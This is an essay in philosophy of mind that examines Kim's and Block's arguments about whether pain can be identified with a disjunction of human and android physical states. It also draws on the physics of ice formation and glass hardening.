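1. The laws of nature guarantee that creatures are in pain exactly when they have B or S.
2. The property of having B or S is heterogeneously disjunctive, so it is not projectible.
3. If the laws of nature guarantee that two properties go together, either both are projectible or neither is.
4. So pain is not projectible.
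5. Scientific kinds are projectible, so pain is not a scientific kind.

A defender of Fodor might object that line 1 contradicts line 2, because there can be no law connecting a heterogeneous disjunction to pain if such disjunctions have no place in laws. Block calls this a red herring. Suppose it is a law that metals expand when heated. Then the laws guarantee that every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. No textbook would list that as a law, but it isn't an accident either. Line 1 needs only this weaker sort of guarantee.

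Line 3 is false if "projectible" describes what people are justified in believing. Someone who had never heard of silicon brains might reasonably generalise from one pain to the next without believing anything about "B or S". Block therefore reads Kim as talking about objective support, the support that some facts give to others whether or not anyone knows about it. Block grants for the sake of argument that such support exists.

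Line 3 also presents Fodor with a dilemma. If pain is projectible, so is the disjunction, and Fodor loses his reason for refusing to reduce pain to it. If neither is projectible, the reduction may fail, but there is also no general science of pain for Fodor to call irreducible. A disjunctivist would welcome the first result, but Kim thought the second more compelling.

Fodor also could not avoid the problem by saying that pain is the second-order property of having some state that fills the pain role. Kim replied that if B and S are the states that fill the role, then having a state that fills it is just having B or S, which is still a disjunction under another description. Block's point about sleeping pills counts against this identity, but Kim's argument requires only that, by a law of nature, something is in pain exactly when it has B or S.

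### Causal powers and separate sciences

Kim's second argument starts from causes instead of evidence. One premise is that science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, so two events belong to the same kind insofar as they can cause similar effects. Another, which Kim called the Causal Inheritance Principle, is that when a physical state realises a mental state on some occasion, the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state on that occasion. Kim thought that anyone who denied this would have to believe in causal powers that appear at the mental level without any physical source, which no serious physicalist could accept.

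A human pain therefore has only the causal powers of B, and Data's pain has only those of S. If those powers differ, the two pains belong to different scientific kinds. Kim suggested that this argument is closely related to the one about jade, since causal powers involve laws and laws are projectible regularities, but he did not work out the connection in detail.

In Data's case, the argument seems to depend on how similar the causal powers have to be. B and S both cause moaning and distraction. If that is enough for a kind, the two pains belong together. They probably don't if we also count finer effects that only a laboratory could detect. Kim's principle allows for degrees of similarity but sets no threshold. Kim could answer that the shared effects have a different physical explanation in each creature, so grouping the pains together would add nothing to those explanations.

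Kim proposed that psychology reduces to physical science separately for each kind of creature. Each physical structure would have its own law connecting pain to a physical state, instead of a single law for all creatures. On this proposal, human beings are in pain exactly when they have B, and androids built like Data are in pain exactly when they have S. Neuroscientists could use the first law to explain human psychology, and roboticists could use the second to explain android psychology. A theory of both would be like a theory of jade, which just combines the theories of jadeite and nephrite. Psychology, Kim wrote, "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science".

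One objection is that human brains also differ from one another, and each changes with injury and age. Kim replied that neuroscientists evidently expect the differences to be small enough to find neural states that most people share. If brains varied enormously, the restricted laws would have to apply to smaller groups, perhaps to single individuals. Research would then hardly be worth the trouble, but each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain. Block takes this further, imagining a science of Ned-pain, or even of Ned-pain-now.

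In an earlier discussion of functionalism, Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Kim offered two answers. A physicalist who accepts disjunctive kinds can say that all pains fall under the disjunction of their realisers, which is the disjunctive answer to the question about Data. Or a physicalist can say that "pain", like "jade", expresses a concept but doesn't pick out a single property. On the second answer, there would still be pains, just as there are pieces of jade, and human pain and android pain would both be properties, but there would be no property of pain in general. Kim called the choice troubling and didn't recommend either option.

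His argument is almost a case for the second answer, since on that view a general science of pain would have no subject matter. It doesn't refute the first answer, because something can be a property without being a scientific kind. But a disjunctivist who accepts the argument has to say that the feeling she shares with Data, however vivid, doesn't support any predictions about him.

### Replies to Kim

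Kim adopted his opponents' assumption that mental states are multiply realised. According to The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, the evidence for multiple realisation, especially of mental states by neural ones, is much weaker than Fodor and others supposed. If so, Kim's argument may pose little threat to ordinary psychology. But Block built multiple realisation into the case of Data, so line 2 still applies there.

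Fodor answered Kim in 1997 in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years*. He argued that jade is a disjunctive property, whereas pain is a multiply realised one. In Block's account of the reply, the difference is between closed and open lists. The list for jade is closed because only the minerals that are actually jade are jade in any possible world, so glass treated to look and behave like jade would not be jade. The list for pain is open because there could be silicon pains even if there are none.

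Block thinks that this distinction helps Kim, because an open list of physical states correlated by law with pain would be even more miscellaneous than a closed one, and even less likely to be projectible. He also doubts that jade is closed, since we might well accept a newly discovered stone with the right look and feel as a third variety. His first point seems decisive unless Fodor can explain why creatures with such different physical make-ups should obey the same psychological laws. Fodor admits in the same paper that he does not know why there is anything except physics, or even how to think about the question (quoted in Loewer 2019, *Why is there Anything Except Physics*). In any case, a disjunctivist can't use the distinction, because her identity claim requires a closed list.

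Hartry Field proposed a counterexample from physics. Rigidity plays a part in the laws of mechanics, although different forces hold glass and ice rigid, so it seems to be both multiply realised and projectible. Block suggests that Kim could reply by distinguishing two properties. A body is ideally rigid if all its points stay at constant distances from one another. The general laws of mechanics are about this geometrical property, which doesn't involve having some force or other. Real rigidity does involve such forces, but if there are laws about when it breaks down, they differ between glass and ice.

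Block replies in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that lines 2 and 5 treat projectibility as all or nothing. He begins with what he calls the Disney Principle. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but in the real world the laws of nature limit what can do either. Something made entirely of gas, for example, probably couldn't think. The more complex a job is, the fewer ways there are likely to be of doing it, and the things that do it must resemble one another to some extent. Natural selection, learning and design also produce similar solutions to similar problems. So the physical states that can realise a mental state may be more alike than Kim and Fodor assumed.

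Block therefore separates two sorts of generalisation. Roger Shepard studied how animals and people extend a response from one stimulus to another, as when someone enjoys an unfamiliar fruit and reaches for a similar one. He found that the probability of extending the response falls exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in a psychological space. He found this pattern in pigeons seeing colours and in people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about what a creature needs, a good engineer would build the same pattern into it. We should therefore expect to find the pattern in the next evolved creature we meet, and even in an intelligent artificial one.

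Other regularities depend on how a particular nervous system is laid out, so we should not expect them in Data. Dentists in the United States Air Force found that some pilots who flew unpressurised planes in the Second World War felt pain related to earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. Changes in pressure had affected their sinuses, and stimulating the lining of the nose can revive old dental pain. Similarly, a person who has lost a hand may feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing fingers, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other.

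Block concludes that kinds are "relative and graded". Pain and its corresponding disjunction may be good kinds for predicting features that design or selection would produce, but poor ones for predicting the quirks of a particular brain. Jade fits this view rather well. Block thinks that finding that jadeite is green gives us some reason to expect nephrite to be green, because people classified both as jade by their appearance. It gives us much less reason to expect the two to have equal density, which played no part in the classification.

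Block summarises this reply more simply in *The Harder Problem*. He says that a property is fit for laws only relative to a level of science, and that both the mental property and the disjunction are fit for the laws of psychology but not for those of physics. The longer version is more plausible, because the phantom hand and the old dental pains are also topics for psychology and don't carry over from one realiser to another, but it also requires conceding more to Kim.

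The reply helps psychologists more than disjunctivists. If the laws of nature allow only certain kinds of machine that feel pain, Data is one of them, but the stipulations leave us no reason to think that these constraints amount to a common physical basis for experience. Most of what we could project from human beings to Data would be features of design, such as Shepard's curve, and a machine without feelings might have those too.

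Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, explores another way of resisting line 2. He describes a dilemma for anyone who uses disjunctions to defend the independence of psychology. The variety of the disjuncts prevents reduction, but it also prevents the generalisations that would make psychology worth defending. He proposes treating disjunctive properties as homeostatic property clusters, which can be natural kinds. In such a cluster, some mechanism keeps a group of properties together, though no one property has to be present in every case. Species are the usual example. No trait is common to every tiger, but inheritance and interbreeding ensure that most tigers have most of the typical traits.

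A cluster could unite varied realisers within one species, or across species with a common ancestor, but it is harder to see how one could unite B and S. Something in human biology keeps the features of human pain together, and something in Data's construction keeps the features of Data's pain together. If these are different mechanisms, we seem to have two clusters. If they are the same mechanism, the human and Data share a nondisjunctive physical property, and the disjunction is no longer heterogeneous. The designer who copied us might link the two, but making a wax apple doesn't create a kind that includes both real apples and wax ones.

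### Why a feeling might be an exception

Kim argues from the disjunction to pain, but line 3 supports the reverse inference equally well. If we had reason to think that pain was projectible, we could infer that "B or S" was projectible too, even if it looked odd to a physicist. Kim noticed this and replied that the inference from the disjunction to pain is stronger for anyone who believes that mental regularities depend on physical facts.

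Block accepts Kim's picture when it is applied to thought, or at least is not troubled by it. Suppose that a person and a machine both think it will rain. They may share only the fact that each satisfies our concept of having that thought. There could then be a science of human thought and a science of machine thought but no science of thought in general, because the word "thought" would cover two different subjects.

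Block's naturalist can't treat pain like this. As a phenomenal realist, she thinks a shared feeling would be more than a shared word, and she presumes it has a scientific nature. She therefore has a reason to resist the conclusion that there is only human pain and android pain. If the shared feeling turned out to be correlated by law with a heterogeneous disjunction, Block says the naturalist's point of view would be "more friendly" to inferring that the disjunction is lawful and real because the feeling is.

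Block already treated consciousness as a special case in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. He objected that pain has no functional analysis of the sort Kim's position requires, and concluded that Kim could not be right in general. He then set consciousness aside so that his reply would not depend on a controversial view of it. He also remarked in a note that thought is a much better candidate than pain for multiple realisation, although Kim usually used pain as his example.

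Block also says that Kim himself hints at the exception, but the hint in the 1992 paper is slight. Kim says that on one conception of pain, it is easy to say what all pains have in common, because "they all hurt". He sets this conception aside because people who hold it would reject reduction anyway and regard any match between pains and physical states as a brute fact. Elsewhere he says that mental properties could have natures of their own, such as a feel, and merely accompany neural properties by law, and he calls this position coherent, at least on the face of it. So Kim recognised that his argument was addressed to functionalists. He did not say that a *physicalist* could believe that all pains share a feeling and still escape his argument, which is what Block's exception requires.

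The reversed inference may also establish less than it seems to, because two things can be really alike without there being laws about what they share. Even if we somehow knew that Data's pain felt exactly like ours, whether we should expect it to make him anxious in the experiment on pains at random intervals would depend on whether the anxiety comes from how pain feels or from the wiring around B. But a disjunctivist thinks that the feeling in us *is* our having B, and that whatever it does in us, B does. If feelings obey further laws that hold for both human beings and Data, she has to accept that two quite different physical states obey the same laws without any common physical explanation. If there are no such laws, calling the disjunction lawful seems to mean little more than that the likeness is real.

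That seems too little to satisfy Kim, who wanted kinds that support predictions. It might be enough for Block's naturalist, who objected only that Kim had treated a real similarity as merely verbal. But she reaches this result by assuming that Data shares our feeling and that the disjunction underlies it. The reversed inference explains how the disjunction could have scientific standing if both assumptions were true, but it doesn't support either assumption.

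Everyone accepts that jade is jadeite or nephrite, although the two minerals are unrelated, so a disjunctivist might cite jade as a precedent. Block accepts the identity too, but only because jade is a "merely nominal category", a grouping held together by a word and a superficial resemblance. The people who carved and sold the stones grouped them by how they looked and how they could be worked. When chemists discovered that the stones were two different substances, they only had to say which minerals the word covers, not explain how the two could be one. It therefore doesn't matter that the disjunction explains nothing. Someone who thought that "pain" was a word of this sort could accept "pain is B or S" just as easily. A phenomenal realist doesn't think so, and she would need a better reason to accept that identity than we need in the case of jade.

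## How a claim of identity earns belief

We believe that water is H2O, that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and that freezing is the formation of a lattice (a regular, repeating arrangement) of H2O molecules. Chemists can observe that water and H2O are found in the same places, and that water freezes when its molecules slow down and link together. But, as with light and electromagnetic radiation, we can't tell from these observations whether the two are identical or only correlated. Block holds that we accept the identities because they belong to the best overall explanation of what we observe. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

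### Why ice floats

Water contracts as it cools, but it begins to expand shortly before it freezes, and the ice floats on the remaining liquid. Block's sketch of the explanation is roughly as follows.

1. The oxygen atom in an H2O molecule has two pairs of electrons that it doesn't share with its own hydrogen atoms. These attract the hydrogen atoms of other molecules, and the attractions are called hydrogen bonds.
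2. When the molecules have a lot of kinetic energy, they move fast enough to break the bonds.
3. As they lose energy, more of the bonds hold. At first this packs the molecules more closely together.
4. As they lose still more, each oxygen atom comes to hold two hydrogen atoms from neighbouring molecules as well as its own two. The result is a lattice in which every oxygen atom is attached to four hydrogen atoms.
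5. The geometry of the bonds leaves gaps in the lattice, so the same number of molecules takes up more room than in the liquid.
6. The lattice is therefore less dense than the liquid, and floats on it.

Water starts expanding before it freezes because parts of the lattice have already begun to form. Block says this expansion starts at about 4 degrees Fahrenheit above freezing. Water is densest at about 4 degrees *Celsius*, or about 7 degrees Fahrenheit above freezing, so he seems to have written the wrong unit, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure.

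The six steps are about molecules, bonds and energy. They don't mention temperature, freezing or ice, which were what we wanted to understand. The identities connect the two. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, sets out the pattern of such explanations, which in this case is:

1. A theory of molecules explains why a fall in the mean kinetic energy of H2O causes a lattice to form.
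2. Water is H2O, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and freezing is lattice formation.
3. So a fall in the temperature of water causes freezing.

The identity "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" is a simplification. Block says in a note that it holds in this form only for gases, and that Paul Churchland has doubted whether a more abstract identity covers everything else. Block thinks Simon Blackburn has dealt with these doubts. But the example is about a liquid freezing, so the simplified identity has to stand in for whatever the correct one is.

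Now suppose that temperature is only correlated with kinetic energy, water with H2O, and freezing with lattice formation. The chemistry is the same, and the lattice still floats. But Block points out that we would not have explained why ice floats, only how something correlated with falling temperature causes something correlated with ice to float on something correlated with liquid water.

We could fill the gap with laws. If it is a law that ice is always where the lattice is, and the lattice is at the top of the glass, then the ice is at the top too. This prediction is right, but the law doesn't explain why ice is always where the lattice is. The lattice rises because it is less dense than the liquid. If the ice is something else, its rising is a second event, and nothing in the chemistry explains it. We would need similar laws for water and temperature, and those would be just as mysterious.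 If the identities are true, only one thing rises, so it isn't surprising that ice and the lattice are always in the same place.

### Three conditions

Block draws a general test from such cases. We have reason to believe an identity if assuming it

- gives us explanations that we would not otherwise have,
- does not take away explanations that we already have, and
- does not raise explanatory puzzles that would not otherwise arise.

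He adds that the reason to believe the identities is that the whole account explains more with them than without them, not that it would be nice if they were true.

The first condition alone would be much too easy to meet, since an identity between any two correlated properties would account for their correlation. *Hypothetical Identities* (Eronen, 2014) gives the example that an organism has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system. It would be a serious mistake to explain this by saying that having a heart is having a circulatory system. Block's second condition seems to rule out this identity correctly. We already explain the correlation by the fact that a network of blood vessels is of little use without a pump. That explanation treats the heart and the vessels as different things, so we would lose it if we accepted the identity.

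An identity can earn belief before it has helped to explain everything it is expected to. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, note that physicists explained the transparency of water in terms of its molecules only very recently, and that the explanation of its fluidity was still in dispute. People already believed that water is H2O, because the identity had helped to explain enough of water's other properties. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig also note that the scientists who wrongly thought that water's molecules could never explain its transparency tended to regard water as distinct from those molecules. So belief in an identity depends on the explanations people still expect from it as well as those it has already provided.

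On the Canberra Plan, by contrast, we come to know identities by deducing them. In his paper on grounding, Block quotes an argument of this kind from Frank Jackson.

1. Temperature in gases is whatever plays the temperature role in gases. (We know this by reflecting on the concept.)
2. Mean molecular kinetic energy plays the temperature role in gases. (Physicists discovered this.)
3. So temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy.

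In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Chalmers and Jackson argue that reductive explanation requires conceptual analysis, replying in part to Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had denied it. Whoever is right about water, a phenomenal realist can't establish an identity for pain by Jackson's method, because she rejects the armchair analysis of pain that the first premise would require.

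The route wouldn't lead to a disjunction anyway. In David Lewis's version, "pain" picks out whichever physical property plays the pain role in the kind of creature being discussed. Like Kim's separate reductions, this identifies pain with B in us and with S in Commander Data, but not with "B or S" in both. A disjunctivist who is also a phenomenal realist therefore needs something like inference to the best explanation.

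### Being in the same place

When Block presented his paper at Rutgers, Tim Maudlin argued that we establish all theoretical identities by finding that the two things are in the same places at the same times. Jaegwon Kim had made a more limited suggestion in a 1999 lecture, that we establish identities between substances, such as water and H2O, in this way. If Maudlin is right, we don't have to compare explanations to establish an identity.

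Block replies that we can't find out that water and H2O coincide without already deciding that they are identical. Molecules constantly move between a glass of water and the air above it. Suppose a chemist who has not yet accepted the identity detects H2O in that air, where nobody can see any water. She could reasonably conclude that H2O is sometimes found where water is not. We say instead that the air contains tiny bits of water, but only because we think those molecules *are* water. The coincidence and the identity are parts of one explanation, and we accept or reject them together.

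Block also doubts that we can separate substances from properties. If we accept that liquid water is H2O without a regular structure and ice is H2O in a lattice, it is hard to deny that freezing is lattice formation.

The example of pain supports his reply. A pain in the hand seems to be in the hand, while the brain state that is supposed to constitute it is in the head, so judged by location alone, they don't coincide. An identity theorist will say that the experience is in the head and only represents something as happening in the hand. That may well be right, but it is a theoretical claim that we couldn't check by measurement before deciding what pain is.

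The fact that two properties always occur together also does not establish that they are identical. Eronen gives the example of fermions, a class of particles that includes electrons. By the laws of physics, a particle is a fermion exactly when it has half-integer spin, but Eronen counts being a fermion and having half-integer spin as different properties. If he is right, then even if every creature in pain were in "B or S", and every creature in "B or S" were in pain, that would not establish that the two are identical.

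### Whether identities only rewrite

Kim later raised a deeper objection in *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work*, a chapter of his book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He argued that identities don't explain anything, and that they are like rules for rewriting that let us restate an explanation we already have.

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig illustrate Kim's objection with the French comics artist Jean Giraud, who also worked as Moebius. Suppose geneticists have explained why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall, and we want to know why Moebius is that height. Learning that Moebius is Giraud gives us the answer, but the explanation comes entirely from the genetics. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig trace the objection to two principles, which give the following argument.

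1. If Giraud is Moebius, then the fact that Giraud is 1.75 metres tall is the same fact as the fact that Moebius is.
2. No fact can help to explain itself.
3. So the fact about Giraud's height, together with the identity, doesn't explain the fact about Moebius's height.

The same argument applies to ice. If ice is the lattice, then the fact that ice floats is the fact that the lattice floats. Hydrogen bonds explain that fact, and the identity adds only a second way to describe it.

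Block answers, in a passage Morris quotes, that "explain" has two senses. In the transparent sense, an explanation of a fact explains it however the fact is described, and Block concedes that Kim is right about this sense. In the opaque sense, the description matters. Someone can have an explanation of lattice formation without having an explanation of freezing, just as she can know that freezing has happened without knowing that a lattice has formed. The identity gives her an explanation of freezing. Morris accepts that this makes it *possible* for identities to explain, but points out that it doesn't prove that they do, or that their explanations are better than the alternatives.

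Even in the transparent sense, Kim's objection seems to leave most of Block's test intact. Before the chemist accepts the identity, she can explain why the lattice floats but not why ice does. Afterwards, nothing about the floating is left unexplained. Kim can say the identity showed her that there was no second fact to explain. Either way, she has fewer unexplained facts than someone who believes only in correlations, and Block's test compares these two positions. Kim could still deny that having fewer unexplained facts is evidence of truth, and according to Eronen he had doubts about inference to the best explanation. But those doubts would apply to the identity of water with H2O as much as to any identity involving pain.

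The objection is more serious for physicalists such as Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, who start from correlations between experiences and brain states and infer identities as the best explanation. Jared Bates defended their inference against Kim by showing that "Everything that has Q has N, and the reverse" follows logically from "Q is N". Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig reply that if Q is N, this correlation is just the fact that everything that has N has N, which needs no explanation. Block's example avoids this problem because rewriting "Cooling water makes it freeze" in terms of molecules gives "Slowing H2O molecules makes them form a lattice", which is not trivial and which chemistry explains. An argument for an identity therefore seems stronger if it starts from pain's causes and effects, and not only from what accompanies it.

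Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig agree that the causal powers of experiences could support an identity claim. But they think this doesn't help physicalists like Block, because the premise that pain has certain causes and effects is also the starting point for a functional definition of pain, and so for a deduction like Jackson's. A phenomenal realist will probably answer that we can know that pain makes people moan even if that isn't part of what "pain" means. We know that aspirin relieves headaches, but nobody thinks that being relieved by aspirin is what makes something a headache.

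Kim also claimed that scientists generally explain correlations by finding a single underlying process or a common cause, not by identifying the correlated things with each other. McLaughlin's counterexample was James Clerk Maxwell, who calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, found that it was very close to the known speed of light, and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Eronen takes this to show that identities have a place in scientific explanation, but not the place McLaughlin gives them. Maxwell was explaining why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, not why light is present whenever the waves are. By Leibniz's law, his identity also implied that the waves would behave like light in other ways, and in the 1880s Heinrich Hertz found that they reflect, refract and interfere.

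Eronen gives a more recent example from the study of vision. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick reported some odd cells in the retinas of cats. These cells made up fewer than one in a hundred of the retina's ganglion cells. They responded sluggishly to light, and their response rose steadily with the light's intensity. Other researchers later discovered rare ganglion cells that contain a pigment called melanopsin and respond to light in the same way. The two groups seem very likely to be the same cells, but when Eronen wrote, nobody had yet checked that everything true of one group was true of the other.

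Eronen concludes that identities between experiences and physical states differ from these scientific identities, because they don't explain why independently discovered properties match and don't lead to further tests. Requiring this of every identity may be too strict, since Block's water example begins with causal relations rather than matching measurements. But an identity that predicted something new would better meet Block's first condition, and Eronen is right that a bare correlation gives us little reason to believe an identity.

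### Explaining without being explained

Block holds that identities can't be explained. In a note, he imagines historians in the distant future who find that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens lived in the same city and married women with the same name. They can sensibly ask why the two lives match, and the answer is that Twain was Clemens. They can't sensibly go on to ask why Twain was Clemens. (They can ask how one man came to have two names, but that is a different question.)

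Block goes on to criticise the disjunctive identity because it doesn't help to explain anything else. He says this criticism is compatible with the claim that no identity has an explanation, because being explained and helping to explain are different things. The identity of Twain with Clemens has no explanation, but it explains a great deal about the two lives.

That seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, but Morris finds a related tension. If "Twain is Clemens" means only that a certain man is himself, then it has no explanation, but it also can't explain why the two lives match. If it does explain the match, that must be because explanations depend on how we describe things, as Block told Kim. But then we can explain some identities too. For example, Twain is Clemens because Twain is Samuel Langhorne and Samuel Langhorne is Clemens. Morris admits this isn't a deep explanation and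 doesn't think it threatens identity theories in general. It also doesn't rescue the disjunctive identity, which still has to help explain something. But it suggests that physicalists should be careful about dismissing a "why" question merely because the answer is an identity.

### What the disjunctive identity would have to explain

To apply the test to consciousness, suppose that Data is in pain. The disjunctivist says that pain is the property of having B or S. Her rivals can say that human pain is B and android pain is S, with no single identity covering both, much as scientists distinguish the hardening of glass from the freezing of water. They can also say that pain is the functional role that B and S share, or that it is something nonphysical that merely accompanies them. Block's test requires her to show that her identity does better overall than these alternatives, in a comparison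 that covers at least the following points.

- **Causes and effects.** The identity should help to explain why injury causes pain and why pain causes moaning and distraction, in human beings and in Data. It should also help with effects that common sense knows nothing about, such as any anxiety that follows from pains at random intervals.
- **Correlations.** It should account for the fact that pain goes with B in human beings and with S in Data.
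- **The shared feeling.** It should explain why a human pain and one of Data's feel alike.
- **Predictions.** It would count in favour of the identity if it led to new discoveries about pain, B or S.
- **Existing explanations.** Whatever neuroscientists can already explain about human pain in terms of B, they should still be able to explain.
- **New puzzles.** The identity shouldn't leave us with questions that its rivals avoid, such as why B and S are on the list and other states are not.

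## Glass hardening and water freezing

When scientists explain how liquids harden, they choose between one disjunctive identity and two separate ones, and Block takes their choice as a guide to what we should say about pain. Water and molten glass both harden as they cool, but only water forms a lattice. We could cover both by saying that to solidify is either to form a lattice or to harden without one. Block thinks that we don't take this identity seriously, and that it is reasonable to treat "pain is B or S" the same way.

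1. Water freezes by forming a lattice. Molten glass hardens into something amorphous, which means that its molecules have no regular arrangement.
2. We could identify solidification with a disjunctive property, lattice formation or amorphous hardening.
3. We prefer two nondisjunctive identities. Freezing is lattice formation, and the hardening of glass is the formation of an amorphous supercooled liquid.
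4. We prefer them because we regard the two processes as fundamentally different, and not as variants of one process.
5. B, the human state, and S, the state of Commander Data's chips, are also fundamentally different, because that is how the case is set up.
6. So the same method counsels against identifying pain with "B or S".

Block grants here that Data is in pain, since otherwise S could not be part of an identity for pain. He also mentions that water itself can harden without forming a lattice if it contains no impurities and cools quickly and continuously.

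### Two ways for a liquid to harden

At its melting temperature, a liquid can turn abruptly into a crystal. *Is glass a state of matter?* (Guiselin, Tarjus and Berthier, 2022) classes this as a first-order transition, in which properties such as volume jump from one value to another. The molecules also give off heat, called latent heat, as they lock into the lattice. A gram of water gives off about 334 joules when it freezes at 0 °C, enough to warm a gram of liquid water from 0 °C to 80 °C. This heat has to escape before more ice can form, so a well-mixed bucket of ice and water stays at 0 °C until all the water has frozen.

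A liquid can stay liquid below its melting temperature until a small cluster of its molecules happens to fall into the right arrangement for a crystal to grow. Physicists call a liquid in this state supercooled. Further cooling changes its structure very little but enormously increases its viscosity, or resistance to flow. *Cryopreservation by Directional Freezing and Vitrification Focusing on Large Tissues and Organs* puts the viscosity at which a liquid counts as a glass at about 10^13 poise, roughly a million billion times that of water at room temperature.

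The liquid reaches this condition at the glass transition temperature. Below it, according to Guiselin and colleagues, very little molecular motion is detectable even over several hundred seconds. The change is gradual, without the jump in volume or the release of latent heat that accompanies freezing. Unlike the melting temperature of ice, the glass transition temperature also depends on how quickly the liquid was cooled. In a liquid that cools slowly, the molecules have more time to rearrange themselves, so they get stuck at a lower temperature and in a slightly different arrangement.

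Some physicists suspect that a sharper transition underlies the gradual hardening of glass. If a liquid stayed in equilibrium while it cooled far enough, it might become an "ideal glass", whose molecules would still be disordered but could be arranged in almost no other way. Guiselin and colleagues describe simplified models in which this transition exists. The transition in these models has no latent heat, so it would still differ from freezing.

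Window glass is easy to make because its melt crystallises slowly, so a glassmaker can let it cool over hours. Pure water must cool much faster to become a glass, and *High-resolution single-particle cryo-EM of samples vitrified in boiling nitrogen* gives past estimates of the required rate ranging from about 100,000 to a trillion kelvins per second. (A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the scale starts at absolute zero.) In *Structure and dynamics of supercooled water*, Krüger, Mowry and Drabbels (2025) report measuring a rate of 6.4 million kelvins per second with microsecond laser pulses inside an electron microscope. At that rate, water at room temperature would reach its glass transition temperature of about 136 kelvins, or −137 °C, in about 25 millionths of a second. Heat can escape this quickly only from a very thin layer, which *MicroCup* (2026) estimates at about 3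 micrometres, less than half the width of a red blood cell.

Block is right that water can harden without a lattice, but he overstates the importance of purity. Removing solid specks helps because they can start crystals. But dissolved substances such as glycerol make it easier to turn water into a glass, which is why biologists add them to tissue before cooling it.

Glassy water also warms differently from ice. *Exploration of vitrification of water and Kauzmann entropy through complex specific heat* (2018) reports that it becomes an extremely viscous liquid at 136 kelvins and turns into crystalline ice at about 150. Both temperatures are more than 120 kelvins below ice's melting point. Researchers have disputed whether the water is really liquid in this narrow range. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Existence of Deeply Supercooled Liquid Water* (2025) describes experiments in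 which researchers stacked films of glassy water made with different isotopes, tracked how the molecules spread between the films as they warmed, and identified a supercooled liquid.

### Whether glass is a supercooled liquid

Block says that glass is, strictly speaking, a supercooled liquid and not a solid. Specialists now distinguish glass from both supercooled liquids and crystals. In *The glassy state of matter*, Zanotto and Mauro (2017) treat these three and the stable liquid as separate states. They define glass as a noncrystalline, nonequilibrium state of matter that "appears solid on a short time scale but continuously relaxes towards ...".

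Jürn Schmelzer and Timur Tropin criticised this definition in *Glass Transition, Crystallization of Glass-Forming Melts, and Entropy* (2018). Zanotto and Mauro answered in a *Comment* (2018), and Schmelzer and Tropin responded in a *Reply* (2018). The *Reply* includes a comparison, based on the work of the physicist Franz Simon, that helps to show how glass differs from a supercooled liquid. A crystal is like a ball at the bottom of the deepest valley in a landscape. A supercooled liquid is like a ball at the bottom of a higher valley, separated from the deepest one by a ridge. A glass is like a ball glued to the side of the higher valley. On Zanotto and Mauro's view, the glue always gives a little, so the ball is creeping towards the bottom of the higher valley, where it would be a supercooled liquid, but hasn't reached it.

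Glass creeps extremely slowly at room temperature. Gulbiten and colleagues (2017), in *Glass Viscosity Calculations Definitively Debunk The Myth Of Observable Flow In Medieval Windows*, calculated that the glass they studied would flow by at most about a nanometre in a billion years. Flow therefore doesn't explain any extra thickness at the bottom of old cathedral windows.

Researchers disagree about whether glass is a solid. Zanotto and Mauro write that glasses "are not true solids" and that they solidify only when they crystallise. They report that Zanotto's laboratory crystallised two kinds of glass in under three months, at 30 to 50 °C below their glass transition temperatures. They expect colder glasses to crystallise too, though it may take longer than the age of the universe. Schmelzer and Tropin answer that some glasses, including a common form of acrylic, never crystallise, and that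 people treat glass as a solid for most practical purposes. IUPAC, which sets standard chemical terminology, likewise notes in its entry *glass* that a glass usually counts as a solid, though some authors prefer to group it with liquids. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) disputes even the claim that glass is out of equilibrium, because it treats any solid as being in equilibrium for as long as its structure stays the same.

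These disputes affect Block's argument because he uses the classification as evidence. He reasons that we would call glass a solid if we preferred the disjunctive explanation, but strictly speaking we don't. Many specialists do call it a solid. That doesn't show they accept the disjunctive explanation, because they may be using "solid" only to describe how a material responds to force. Mauro himself says, in Penn State's *Researcher uses Westminster Abbey windows to shine light on glass myth*, that glass responds mechanically as a solid.

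Suppose a solid is anything that keeps its shape under ordinary forces for as long as we are likely to watch it. Ice and window glass are then both solids. We can still use "crystallisation" for the formation of a lattice and "glass transition" for the hardening of glass, as both sides in the dispute do. Step 3 is correct if we replace "freezing" with "crystallisation" and describe the hardening of glass as the formation of a glass, not of a supercooled liquid. But we should reject the suggestion that we refuse to give the products of the two processes a common name.

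The mechanical definition also provides a third option besides one disjunctive identity and two separate ones. Physicists can say what ice and glass have in common without listing the two cases. In both, each molecule vibrates about a nearly fixed position and rarely leaves it, which is why both keep their shape. Being solid can therefore be one property with one physical explanation, even though liquids become solid in two ways.

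### When a difference is fundamental

Block calls our notion of a fundamental difference important but vague, and he doesn't define it. The physics of hardening gives some idea of how scientists apply the notion.

We say that molten iron and water both freeze, even though metallic bonds hold iron atoms together and hydrogen bonds hold water molecules together. Ice can also have different lattices, since the ice in a freezer is hexagonal, while glassy water turns into cubic ice when it warms. But a drop of pure water can become either ice or glass depending on how fast it cools, so two processes can be fundamentally different even when the material is the same. Block mentions glassy water only in passing, but it suits his purposes better than window glass because no one could think that the important difference is between water and silica.

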